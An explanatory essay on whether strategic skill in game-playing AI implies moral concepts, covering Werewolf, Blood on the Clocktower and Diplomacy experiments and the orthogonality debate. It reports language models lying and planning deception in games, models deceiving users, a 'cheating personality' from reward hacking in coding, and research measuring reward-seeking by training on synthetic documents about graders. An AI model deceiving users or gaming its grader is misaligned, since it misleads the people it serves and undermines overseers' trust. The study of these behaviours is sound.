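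The advantage of general models is that they can apply what they learn in one game to others. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained a small model on three games with hidden roles and open conversation. Against a much larger model, its win rate rose from 33 to 81 percent in those games and from 39 to 54 percent in three games it had not trained on. Some of what this model learned carried over to new games, whereas Pluribus could not have used its bluffs outside hold'em. Winning these games takes teamwork and deduction as well as lying, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from better deception.

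### Lying as an assigned role

In Werewolf and similar games, some players secretly belong to a team that has to deceive the rest. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, Google DeepMind, 2026) presents Werewolf as a way to test how well models deceive and detect deception without real-world stakes. Earlier studies cited in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that reasoning models are often better at deceiving than at detecting deception.

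The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, a more elaborate relative of Werewolf. The evil team includes a Demon who kills a player each night, and the whole group votes each day on whom to execute. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the best player. Its rating implies it would beat Claude Opus 4.6, released seven months earlier, in about 92 percent of games.

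In one game, GPT-6 Astra's Demon posed as the Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil. An evil teammate, whose power would keep working after it died, privately suggested that the Demon accuse it. The good players executed the teammate, confirmed that it had been evil, and trusted the Demon until it won.

In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played an evil character who would become the new Demon if the current one died. In its private reasoning, it noted that the other players would not be able to tell this had happened. In public, it called for the Demon's execution and proposed that, if the game then continued, the group should execute the player who claimed to be the Saint. That player was telling the truth, and executing the Saint would make the evil team win.

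Unlike the transcripts of Cicero's North Sea promise, these records include a private plan alongside the public message. They also show a fuller form of deception than Pluribus's bluffs, because Opus 5.5 planned for the other players to draw a specific false conclusion about the Saint. A model's written reasoning may leave out part of what drives its choices, but it is still better evidence than Cicero's explanations because the model writes it before acting and can use it to choose what to do.

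As with bluffing in poker, none of this is evidence that the models lack moral concepts, because a player who refused to lie as the Demon would spoil the game for everyone else.

### Deception that nobody asked for

Models' behaviour reveals more when neither the rules nor the prompt calls for lying. *Age of LLM* (2026) describes a two-player war game in which the prompt gave only the rules. The researchers matched each message with what its sender did in the same turn. Models mentioned building a missile silo much less often than routine actions, and often talked about their economy instead. Once a launch was ready, they announced it 48 percent of the time. About 28 percent of the losing side's final messages contained threats or boasts, which the researchers count as bluffs.

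The models evidently didn't need to be told to conceal things. But keeping quiet about a weapon is ordinary good play in a war game, and a losing player's threat is not necessarily false. In Payne's *Shall we play a game?* (2026), models playing the leaders of fictional nuclear powers could announce one intention and then act on another. They attempted deception and reasoned about it at length, but many people would also expect some deceit in this role.

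Prompts in other experiments come closer to permitting deception. In the international relations scenario of *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), the prompt described points as the only measure of the models' performance and messages as tools for influencing behaviour. A model that misleads its partner under those instructions may just be doing what the researchers seemed to want.

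### What would show a moral concept at work

If a model refused to tell a lie that its instructions called for, but went along with similar requests that involved no lying, that would be one sign that its concept of lying affects its conduct. Duffy and colleagues came close to testing this when they told models playing Turkey to win over hostile rivals by a set method, which in some cases was lying. They report no refusals. Lies and sincere apologies both worked markedly better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness.

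It would be stronger evidence if a model recognised that breaking its word would benefit it and kept its word anyway. The best candidate is Claude 4 Opus. Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy*, a launch post by the developers of a public version of the game for language models, says that Claude "refused to betray anyone—even when losing", while o3 won by lying and backstabbing. Consistent with this, Duffy and colleagues report that the other models came to rate their rivals as enemies as they gained territory, but Claude 4 Opus did not.

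The launch post gives no betrayal rates, and Claude 4 Opus was not one of the four models whose promises Duffy and colleagues tracked. The model may have overlooked chances to betray its allies, or preferred peace for reasons unrelated to promises. Its private diaries could help explain its behavior if they show it noticing a chance to gain by betraying an ally and rejecting it because it had given its word.

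Opus 5.5's lies in Blood on the Clocktower don't necessarily mean that Anthropic's later models are less scrupulous. A Diplomacy player can try to win honestly, but a player with the Demon role in Clocktower can't. A player who understands the difference might keep promises in Diplomacy and lie freely in Clocktower.

Guilt is harder to interpret. A model that wrote in its diary that attacking an ally would be wrong, and attacked anyway, would have the concept of wrongness without acting on it, like the amoralist or a person with a weak will. An apology sent to the victim would show much less, because apologies can be useful. The "sincere" apologies in the Turkey experiment were a response to instructions. The private reasoning in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) is more suggestive. When models could talk to each other, they wrote about reassurance, following through and the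 danger of "betraying" an established pattern. But betrayal might be dangerous only because the other side would retaliate.

The most informative experiment would test the same model inside and outside a game, which none of the studies above does. Researchers could give a model a secret that it would benefit from hiding, first as a player in a bargaining game and then as an assistant negotiating a real contract, with the same payoffs and no encouragement to deceive. A model that bluffed in the game but was honest about the contract, even though honesty got it a worse deal, would be distinguishing a bluff in a game from a lie outside one, which Cicero couldn't do. A model that lied in both would be using its strategic skill wherever it was useful. A model that refused to bluff even in the game might have a strong commitment to honesty, or only a habit of telling the truth even when the players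 have agreed that bluffing is allowed.

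## What narrow systems prove about intelligence and morality coming apart

It is hard to tell what a language model's lies show about its morals, because the model may have moral concepts and not act on them. AlphaZero and Pluribus are simpler cases. They have no moral concepts at all, and people such as David Dalrymple have drawn a wider lesson from that. Written out, the argument has four steps:

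1. AlphaZero and Pluribus have strategic skill.
2. They have no moral concepts.
3. So strategic skill does not require moral concepts.
4. So a much more capable system could lack moral concepts too.

The argument's two premises, that some game-playing programs have strategic skill and that they lack moral concepts, are secure. KataGo's losses to the ring attack show that its skill at Go has large gaps, but it is still skilled, since it beats almost everyone who plays normally. AlphaZero receives the same input whether a game is honest or corrupt, so its network can't represent the difference. Cicero doesn't belong in the argument, because its language model learned from people's accusations and apologies and may have picked up some representation of betrayal.

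Step 3 follows if it means that strategic skill at some game can exist without moral concepts, since one example is enough to prove that. It doesn't follow that every kind of strategic skill can exist without them. Similarly, a pocket calculator proves that a machine can do arithmetic without language, but not that a machine could teach arithmetic without language.

The argument becomes broader at step 4. If "more capable" means better at Go, the conclusion holds, because a stronger Go program would still represent only the game. If it means capable at most of what people do, no game program is an example, and the argument needs another reason to expect intelligence and morality to remain separate. The further claim that the systems people build will probably have intelligence without morality needs evidence about how people build them.

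The argument is also about concepts, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about goals. AlphaZero has no concept of betrayal, but most people who worry about superintelligence have in mind a machine that understands what betrayal is and doesn't care.

### A game with nothing moral in it

One might object even to step 3, because a Go program has no moral facts to learn from, so its lack of moral concepts is no evidence about a system that has such facts. Müller and Cannon (2021) come close to this objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* when they point out that a chess program has no information about the rest of the world, not even what the pieces look like.

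The objection doesn't affect step 3, since an example proves that something is possible whatever the explanation for it. The example also refutes the view that skill alone brings morality. Armstrong repeats an online commentator's question about how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. No level of chess skill would make it do so. But someone who believes that broad understanding leads to morality can agree, because the chess computer has no information about hungry people.

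The missing case is a program that learns from scratch, encounters promises, becomes good at exploiting them, and still forms no concept of betrayal. Kramár and colleagues' Diplomacy agents don't qualify. The researchers wrote the negotiating procedures by hand, so even the Conditional Deviator, which broke agreements for gain, had no chance to learn what a promise is.

### Whether general intelligence includes reflecting on goals

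Müller and Cannon mainly criticize a short argument that AI threatens human survival. Its premises are the orthogonality thesis and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They accept both premises, but they think "intelligence" means something different in each. Escaping human control would take general intelligence, meaning human abilities and more. The orthogonality thesis says that a machine could have any goal, and it requires only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at serving whatever goal the machine has. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises.

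Müller and Cannon use game programs as their example of instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo far surpasses people at Go but endangers nobody, because it can't step outside the "frame" of the board. To become dangerous, it would have to notice, for example, that it depends on electricity or that it could bribe its opponent. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out which problem matters and may give up a battle to win the war.

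Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved program called AlphaGo+++. Writers on AI risk accept that it could realise it can't win if someone turns it off, but they seem to assume it will never realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this line arbitrary. They see no reason why a program that can work out what is relevant to its goal would stop before asking whether the goal is worth pursuing. On their view, the narrowness that makes AlphaGo harmless also keeps it from thinking about ethics, so AlphaGo is a poor guide to a machine without that narrowness.

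In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström draws a line, which he thinks isn't arbitrary, between being able to consider a thought and being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider anything a person can, including the thought that promises ought to be kept. It needn't accept that thought, just as greater intelligence wouldn't lead anyone to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. To an agent whose only goal is to win at Go, "better" means winning more games, and keeping a promise that affects no game isn't better in that sense.

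Reflection wouldn't normally change the agent's goal either, because the agent would judge any new goal by its current one, as Bostrom's sand-counter does. Häggström allows for exceptions. If a machine wanted only paperclips, a stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the machine changed its goal, and promise to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The machine would then agree to change its goal because that would result in more paperclips.

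This reply assumes that the agent starts with a definite final goal. AlphaZero's designers gave it one by defining a win, but people often revise what they want, and one commenter on Armstrong's paper doubted that humans have goals in the strict sense. Dung answers in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a human's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. Alternatively, he says, AI systems may differ from people in this respect. Neither answer shows that a large learned system would have one fixed goal. If its goals were as indefinite as a person's, reflection might well change them.

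Häggström admits a second gap in his argument. If there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and whoever discovers them will act on them, then a superintelligence would give up its goal of making paperclips, and his assumption that it could keep that goal would be false. He doubts that all three conditions hold but doesn't claim to refute them. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 percent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are such truths. Only 41 percent leaned towards internalism, which ties moral judgement to motivation. Dung adds that internalism wouldn't protect anyone, since a machine could still kill people even if its moral judgements didn't count as sincere.

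Häggström and Dung defend orthogonality well, but orthogonality is a different claim from step 4. Häggström's Go player can think about promises, and Dung allows that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world. Both machines, unlike AlphaZero, understand morality, but they lack a motive to follow it.

### Whether moral and other reasoning share abilities

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that morality is more like a use of general abilities than a separate part that engineers add to a finished intelligence. A general intelligence needs these abilities anyway, and they include working out what others want, telling accidental acts from intentional ones and imagining how a plan will turn out. If Railton is right, a machine that couldn't respond to moral features of a situation would probably be worse at other things too.

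Much of Railton's evidence comes from children. By nine months, infants can infer people's goals from their behaviour. By the end of their first year, they have begun to use signs of intention to predict what someone will do next, to decide whom to learn from, and to tell accidental harm from harm done out of ill will. Brain imaging also supports his view, since moral judgement relies heavily on a network that also handles memory, imagined futures and other people's mental states. Psychopaths tend to have poor attention and impulse control and to misjudge the bad consequences of their actions, even for themselves, although films often portray them as masterminds.

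Railton also polled his students about runaway trolleys. In one case, they could save five workers by beckoning to a man, who would step onto the track and stop the trolley with his body. Between 60 and 70 percent said they shouldn't beckon. In another, they could wave five workers off the track, but the same gesture would lead a bystander to step onto it and die. Between 70 and 90 percent said they should wave, although one person dies and five are saved in both cases. Most students also said they would lose trust in a roommate who had beckoned, but not in one who had waved. Railton suggests that moral intuition draws on an everyday ability to predict what sort of person would do such a thing. He concedes that classroom polls are only suggestive.

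A Go program never has to judge whom to trust, so its success doesn't count against Railton. His evidence gives good reason to expect that a system able to deal with people in general would acquire moral concepts, but less reason to expect that it would behave well. Dung replies that shared abilities would make a superintelligence good at moral reasoning without giving it moral goals. Railton also separates the two, saying that an artificial system could both model other people's states from their behaviour and give their goals "intrinsic weight" when it chooses. The need to predict people explains why a system would model them, but not why it would give their goals that weight.

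Railton's argument rests on cooperation. People with Machiavellian personalities can prosper by exploiting a trusting community, but he doubts that they could build and sustain one, and he expects societies that share to learn more than those in which a few dominate. He hopes that superintelligent machines would see that humans are worth more as partners than as "peons or fodder". But this gives a machine a reason to cooperate with people only while it needs them. The evidence from psychopaths is also hard to apply to machines, because the same brain disorder might cause both their callousness and their bad planning, without either causing the other.

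### Armstrong's case for a general intelligence with any goal

Armstrong argues that a general intelligence could have almost any goal, and he hardly uses game programs to support this. He excludes goals too complicated for the agent to use and goals about its own intelligence, such as wanting to be an idiot. He then argues that anyone who denies the claim must believe there is some goal for which a society would have to fail to build an efficient agent, even if it was highly motivated and had a million years and huge resources.

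His most concrete argument uses an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that only answers questions about the world. Suppose a human-level AI has an arbitrary goal, such as covering Norway in tulips. It lists possible actions, queries the Oracle about what each would lead to, and picks the one that produces the most tulips. Together, the two machines pursue the goal with superhuman skill. Anyone who denied that this could work would have to claim that nobody could build an Oracle, or that its predictions would fail whenever the wrong sort of agent asked for them.

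A commenter on the paper suggested that an AI might need "philosophical ability" to improve itself beyond some level, and that this ability might lead every such AI to the same goal. Armstrong couldn't rule this out, but he answered that he meant to show only that such convergence is very unlikely, and that nobody knows enough about philosophy to call it likely. The commenter still thought "very unlikely" was too strong. The Oracle makes the commenter's idea less plausible, though, because a separate machine with terrible aims could use the Oracle's philosophical ability instead of having its own, as long as the Oracle kept answering.

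The Oracle would have moral concepts, because it couldn't forecast what people will do without predicting when they will feel cheated or betrayed. So Armstrong's argument, like Häggström's, supports the possibility of a general intelligence that is indifferent to morality, but not of one that lacks moral concepts.

Dung uses game-playing systems to argue that the reward determines the goal in reinforcement learning, and that engineers can train the same kind of system to maximise almost any reward. Video-game programs have moved in circles to collect points instead of playing the game as their designers intended. If DeepMind had reversed the sign of AlphaZero's results, the same procedure would have trained it to lose at chess. This is better evidence for orthogonality than AlphaZero's lack of moral concepts, because it concerns goals. But Dung leaves open whether training with almost any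 reward could also produce a system that can handle a wide range of real-world tasks.

### Whether separation is likely in practice

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people often confuse what is possible with what is likely when they discuss orthogonality. In one informal poll it reports, 14 of 16 respondents took the orthogonality thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. When the poll used different wording, 10 of 13 picked answers about mere possibility. The post also lists reasons why intelligence and acceptable goals might go together in practice. For example, nearly all developers want AI that people can live with, and modelling social behaviour might require some real sense of social responsibility.

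Armstrong agrees that the possibility will matter less with time. He expects that by the time the first human-level AI is about to be built, researchers will know roughly which goals it is likely to have. These would be either the goals its designers wanted or the results of particular mistakes.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that the mistakes seen so far show much about advanced systems. Many of the examples come from very simple systems, such as a program that had learned to open chests with keys but went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad notes that a language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. He also asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is weak evidence of what it would do, since an indifferent machine could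 say the same. But his caution about generalising from simple systems is sound, and it applies to AlphaZero as much as to the key collector.

A bolder objection is that an intelligence without a rich set of values wouldn't work outside a game. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) bases this objection on the frame problem, the impossibility of examining every consequence that might matter. Even chess, with about 30 moves available at each of 60 turns, allows around 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. Living things cope because their many values direct their attention to what is relevant. Heylighen concludes that a machine that pursued only one goal would remain stuck in a small niche.

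AlphaZero is a counterexample to part of this argument. It faces those same chess sequences with a single goal, and it learned from wins and losses which few moves to examine. Heylighen is right that a capable agent needs learned judgements of relevance, but chess shows that these judgements needn't be moral or come from more than one goal. However, AlphaZero had fixed rules, a clear result and millions of games to learn from. Nobody can replay a war or a famine millions of times, so learning from a single goal may work much less well in the open world.

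### Widening AlphaZero's training

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, is attempting something like the step from games to general intelligence. Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026) describes him as a leading advocate of reinforcement learning who argued that only this method could produce AI that surpasses human knowledge. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that his company, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to build superintelligence using the methods behind DeepMind's game programs.

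Suppose engineers broaden AlphaZero's training in stages, but it still learns only from experience, without human text, and its only reward is its own score. At what stage would representing people's interests help it score higher, and would that representation be a moral one?

A Go program represents its opponent's interests trivially, since its estimate for the opponent is its own estimate with the sign reversed. It has nothing else to learn about what the opponent wants.

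Adding more two-player zero-sum games would leave that shortcut in place, though the program would have to learn more about how each game works. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) describes a 2025 proof by Richens and colleagues that an agent that performs well enough on every goal in a sufficiently rich family of tasks must contain a world model, meaning a good estimate of what will happen after each action. The proof covers agents that can see their whole environment and don't act at random, so it doesn't strictly apply to poker or to people. But where other players help determine what happens next, a good world model would presumably have to include them.

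A program can treat the other player's gain as its own loss in a zero-sum game such as Go, but this shortcut fails in other games. Suppose the program and a partner have to divide two hats and four books. Each hat is worth 5 points to the program, and the books are worth nothing to it. Each book is worth 2 points to the partner, and each hat 1. A program using the shortcut would try to keep books that are worthless to it. If it has worked out what the partner wants, it can offer all the books, keep both hats, and finish with 10 points to the partner's 8. A separate representation of the partner's interests is therefore useful here, but it isn't yet a moral one, because it only has to predict which offers the partner will accept.

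A program that trades with thousands of strangers in a market might have less need to represent their individual interests. It can do well by predicting prices, which reflect what people are able and willing to pay. Someone who desperately needs a medicine but has no money doesn't add to demand for it, so a program could become an excellent trader without representing this person at all. Wider training therefore doesn't always give a program a fuller picture of other people.

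Lasting relationships with staff, suppliers and customers would change this. People turn down unfair offers even when refusing leaves them worse off, forgive accidents, hold grudges and warn their friends. Facebook's bargaining program lost deals partly because it had practised against a partner that gave in too easily. The widened program would need an internal state to avoid such losses, one that responds to both a leaked secret and a short delivery, but not to a delay with a good excuse.

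The program would also have to detect wrongs that don't involve it. If a miller cheats a baker, the baker's friends may stop buying from the miller, and a program that trades with any of them needs to predict this. Railton notes that infants likewise watch how people treat others before deciding whom to learn from. A detector that covers betrayals of anyone may also be simpler than one that first checks whether the program's own score is at stake, so the program might recognise betrayals even among strangers. It would then have a moral concept, or at least a concept of what people call betrayal.

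Using the concept to make predictions is still different from caring about the people involved. Suppose the program scores each deal as

own gain + w × partner's gain

where w is the weight it gives to the partner. One deal brings the program 10 points and secretly costs the partner 8. Another brings the program 9 and the partner 5. With w at zero, the program chooses the secret harm. With w above 1/13, it chooses the fair deal. It could know exactly the same things about the partner in both cases.

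Training on the program's own score doesn't directly push w above zero, but it might do so indirectly. If partners could inspect the program before dealing with it, a real commitment to fairness would attract more deals, as Bostrom's example of a promise-keeping agent suggests. Habit might also raise w. Köster and colleagues' agents kept avoiding a harmless taboo berry when nobody was there to punish them, and a program that had usually been caught cheating might likewise stay fair when it could cheat safely. But the more capable the program became, the better it would be at telling when cheating was safe.

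## Whether moral concepts come first only in systems trained on human text

A program that learned only from its own score might eventually come to recognise betrayal, if its score depended on lasting relationships with people. David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, thinks a system could get there much faster by learning human concepts. In a January 2026 dialogue with Alfour about whether language models have learned what it means to be good, he said he had changed his mind twice. Until 2012 he believed that a system superhuman in every kind of thinking would also be superhuman at morality. From 2016 to 2023 he took AlphaZero and similar systems as strong evidence that a system could have strategic ability without moral ability. He still thinks this is possible, but he now believes the most efficient way to gain strategic skill is to learn nearly all human concepts and then correct them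 by finding more coherent explanations, which would make alignment much easier than he had thought.

His evidence is a change he sees in language models somewhere between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. He thinks they stopped merely mirroring human values and grasped the "natural abstraction" of good, roughly a concept that very different learners would all arrive at because it reflects something real. He compares them to a student who has grasped differentiation. The student still makes mistakes in exams, but different ones, which practice is much more likely to correct.

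The claim that moral concepts come first is about what works in practice, so it could be true of today's language models and false of systems built differently. That order might depend on human data, on which part of a system chooses its actions, or on what training follows the training on text.

### Alfour's objections

Gabriel Alfour denies that anyone, human or machine, has found a natural abstraction of good. He thinks people reason best about morality in narrow areas close to ordinary experience, and that their intuitions and moral theories fail badly elsewhere. He thinks someone who had discovered what good is should be able to say which constitutions are better, or what an entity with power over everyone else should do. He finds language models little help with such questions. He says their answers contradict each other and depend heavily on the prompt, and that the models regularly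 lie to him. Dalrymple agrees that models often try to deceive their users, but he thinks they understand what good is and don't reliably act on it.

Dalrymple also compares morality to computing integrals, where a simple concept underlies many tricks that seem unrelated. Alfour replies that we would then expect a canonical definition of morals and whole classes of moral problems with known solutions. Dalrymple answers that people could find the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral. He counts the rule of law and the rights to life and property as similar early solutions in morality. Alfour thinks the many qualifications on those rights show that people don't really understand them.

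Alfour is also suspicious of the evidence. Dalrymple regained his confidence over a year of talking to language models about the subject, and Alfour thinks long exposure to any source changes a person's associations and tastes, whether or not the source is right. Alfour would give more weight to impressions from someone who had put models in many real moral situations and classified how they acted. His objection is a good reason to doubt that models went through a sudden transition, since Dalrymple offers no measurement of one.

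The claim that the order is reversed, with moral concepts coming first, holds up better against these objections than Dalrymple's broader claim. A system can have a concept of betrayal without being able to settle the ethics of abortion, and most people are in the same position. Alfour himself says that language models can more easily understand people's understanding of good than good itself, and the reversed order requires only the former. But if models have learned only what people think, they may share people's failures in unfamiliar situations, and a very powerful AI would create many such situations.

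### Diplomacy without human data

Researchers at Meta have come close to testing whether human concepts are an efficient route to strategic skill. They used no-press Diplomacy, a version of the board game in which players can't send messages and have to communicate through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit to show that they want an alliance.

A player in Diplomacy often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn, so earlier programs had started by imitating people. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA without any human games. Its networks began at random and learned from self-play in a repeating cycle:

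1. A policy network proposed a small set of promising actions for each player.
2. The program estimated how good each combination of actions was and calculated an approximate equilibrium among them, using a relative of the regret method behind Pluribus.
3. It looked for better actions by changing the orders of a few neighbouring units in the actions it already had. If a change did well enough against the equilibrium, the program added it to the set and recalculated.
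4. The networks learned to predict the resulting policies and values.

DORA became superhuman at a two-player version of the game, France against Austria. In the seven-player game, a program that had learned from human games did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single copy of DORA also underperformed against six such programs. Bakhtin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the game has more than one equilibrium, and that self-play had settled on one that doesn't fit the way people play. A driver who has only practised on the left side of the road would have similar trouble in a country that drives on the right.

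DORA and three other programs then played with people in a 200-game tournament, described in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Each program played 50 games, each with six people who knew that one player was a program but not which one. The ranks are out of the 43 participants who played at least five games.

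| Program | Use of human games in training | Mean score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger penalty for straying from human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a penalty that was sometimes very weak | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Learned the best reply to players who imitate people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

An equal share of the points would be 14.3 percent, so DORA did about as well as an average participant, which is respectable but far from superhuman. The standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points, so the results don't show that Diplodocus is better than the best people. The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three times its standard error, so it is much less likely to be luck.

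Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and all of them thought DORA was weak. One wrote that it didn't seem to account for vindictiveness. In one game, DORA, playing Turkey, repeatedly seemed to play as if Russia wouldn't attack. Another thought it attacked too many players at once without accounting for how this would turn them against it. Opponents in self-play retaliate only when it helps them win, so DORA had little chance to learn how people react to an attack.

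These results support a limited version of Dalrymple's claim. Human data was useful because the other players were human. DORA did very well without it when playing copies of itself, and AlphaGo Zero had already become stronger at Go than a version that started from human games. So human concepts are most likely to be efficient where success depends on people, as it does in most business or political work but not in, for example, proving theorems.

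### Whether learning conventions means learning morality

Diplodocus's play is not clear evidence that it learned something moral from people. One expert praised Diplodocus-High for its discipline in letting a weak ally survive when it could easily have taken the ally's territory. Another said it was the program they would least like to work with, because it seemed to be "very much in it for itself".

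The second description fits the way Diplodocus chose its moves. Like Cicero's planner, it used the piKL algorithm, in which a higher value of the constant λ keeps a player closer to human habits. After the first turn, Diplodocus allowed for each player's λ to be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.1, but chose its own move with λ at 0.0001. In the earlier example, people attack 10 percent of the time, and attacking is worth 0.25 and retreating 0.20. A player with λ at 0.1 attacks about 15 percent of the time, while a player with λ at 0.0001 is practically certain to attack. Diplodocus therefore used human habits mainly to predict other players and estimate how games would go, and those habits hardly constrained its own moves.

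Many of the habits it learned were also conventions rather than moral rules. A support order signals friendship only because players treat it that way, and another group could use a different signal. Breaking a convention by mistake causes confusion, whereas betrayal wrongs someone even when everyone understands the signals. Vindictiveness is closer to morality, since people resent some attacks more than others. But a program can predict retaliation from the attack alone. It doesn't have to distinguish a treacherous attack from a fair one unless people respond to them differently. In a game without messages, players can show that they thought they had an agreement only through their orders.

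Human moves are also a poor source for learning that distinction. They record what people did, including their betrayals of allies, but not what anyone thought of it. Text includes complaints, excuses and the opinions of people who weren't playing. A model that predicts this text has to track judgements about dealings in which it has no stake. The Sanctioning Agents in Kramár and colleagues' experiments never did this. If the reversed order does depend on human data, text is probably much more important than records of behaviour.

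In *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), the philosopher Travis LaCroix argues for the stronger claim that natural language is necessary for robust value alignment. Diplomacy offers some reason to agree. A support order can show goodwill, but it can't express "stay out of Burgundy unless Germany attacks me", and two players who can't state such a condition can hardly agree on what would break it. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that a program that learned to communicate purely by self-play would almost certainly not use English.

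LaCroix's claim is about alignment, which requires more than moral concepts. Infants can tell accidental harm from ill will before they can talk, so some foundations of moral concepts don't seem to need language. Even if a system needs language, it could learn language without predicting a huge body of text. Children learn to talk from people who also respond to what the children do. A machine that learned this way would pick up language and social skill together, and it isn't obvious that its moral concepts would come first.

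### Learning from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton want AI to rely much less on human text. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argued that imitating people can't take AI far beyond what people already know. They expect agents to learn mainly from their own experience, over long periods, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world. If a user wanted to get fitter, for example, the reward could depend on their heart rate, sleep and steps.

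Silver now has a company called Ineffable Intelligence. Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from their own experience "rather than from us", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton and Javed think the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep correcting its approximations. Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

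If these companies succeed with little or no human text, their systems could again acquire strategic skill before moral concepts. An agent that learns to trade, negotiate or manage a warehouse from its own results might learn which customers will pay late long before it has any concept of a broken promise. An agent trained on the fitness reward could raise a user's step count by lying about the bus timetable, and nothing in the measurements would show that it had lied.

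But such an agent's experience would include people, so it wouldn't be as isolated as DORA was in training. Customers would complain to it, and users could change its reward. The seven-player results suggest that who an agent trains with matters a great deal. An agent that learned mostly among people might slowly acquire human moral concepts, whereas one that learned mostly among copies of itself might develop norms that work well for the copies and badly for us. Training can sustain a norm whether or not it makes sense to people. Köster and colleagues' berry-eating agents, for example, learned to enforce a pointless taboo.

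Dalrymple could reply that no such agent yet rivals the language models, whose makers started with text because it worked. This point is reasonable about the present but would be weaker as a prediction, because Go programs also learned from human games at first, and AlphaGo Zero later did better without them.

### Which part chooses the action

A system can also learn from a great deal of human text and still choose its actions without using any moral concept. For example, whatever Cicero's language model learned about betrayal from text could affect the messages Cicero wrote, but a separate planner chose the orders.

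We therefore learn little from asking which ability came first in Cicero. Its language model learned from text, and its value network learned strategy by self-play. Even if the language model had a concept of betrayal from the start, Meta could not have used it to teach the planner, because no connection between the two let the concept affect the planner's values.

Meta could have built such a connection. Suppose the language model estimated the probability that each possible move would betray someone, and the planner subtracted 0.03 times that probability from the move's value. In the earlier example, Cicero has told a neighbour that it will hold its position. Holding is worth 0.30 and attacking 0.32. If the language model puts the chance of a betrayal at 0.05 for holding and 0.90 for attacking, the values become

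hold: 0.30 − 0.03 × 0.05 ≈ 0.299

attack: 0.32 − 0.03 × 0.90 = 0.293

With the same planner and language model, Cicero would now keep its promises. But a planner that picks the highest-scoring of many moves will tend to favour betrayals that the language model fails to detect, much as training led the adversary to positions that KataGo evaluated wrongly.

A general language model that plays Diplomacy by itself doesn't have this division. The same network writes the messages and the orders, so its moral concepts can affect its moves directly, though they may not. The division could return if developers gave the model a strong planning program and told it to follow the program's recommendations. A negotiating assistant might then discuss fairness well while a separate optimiser set its offers.

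The reversed order is therefore most useful for a broadly capable system whose first and largest training stage is predicting human text, and only if that system also makes its own decisions. The size of that stage matters because, as companies spend more on reinforcement learning, text prediction may still come first but no longer be the largest stage.

### Reinforcement learning after the text

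Dalrymple himself thinks later training does damage. When Alfour complained that Claude Opus is deceptive, Dalrymple blamed reinforcement learning on programming tasks, which he said "brings forward a cheating personality" that had earned reward during training. He thinks the model learned to associate coding with amorality, and that hostile instructions from the companies that deploy it make this worse. If he is right, the same model should behave well in conversation but worse on work tasks such as programming.

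In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied what they call reward-seeking. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's work, and the model might learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards instead of what its developers want. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards the right things. Bensinger's example of an AI that produces diamonds in training while wanting something else illustrates the same problem.

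To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about its grader. They wrote thousands of artificial memos, news articles and other documents that took some fact about the grader for granted, and trained the model on them as if they were ordinary text. They didn't put the information in the prompt because a model might recognise this as a test.

Their first attempts failed for an interesting reason. A model that learned that one authority preferred a certain style of code often inferred that other authorities preferred it too. So they trained two copies of each model on opposite stories. In one, the grader rewards a feature and the developer or user prefers the alternative. In the other, the preferences are reversed. If R is the share of answers that contain the feature, G the grader and D the other authority, the measure is

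gap = logit R(G for, D against) − logit R(G against, D for)

where logit R is the natural logarithm of R/(1 − R). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

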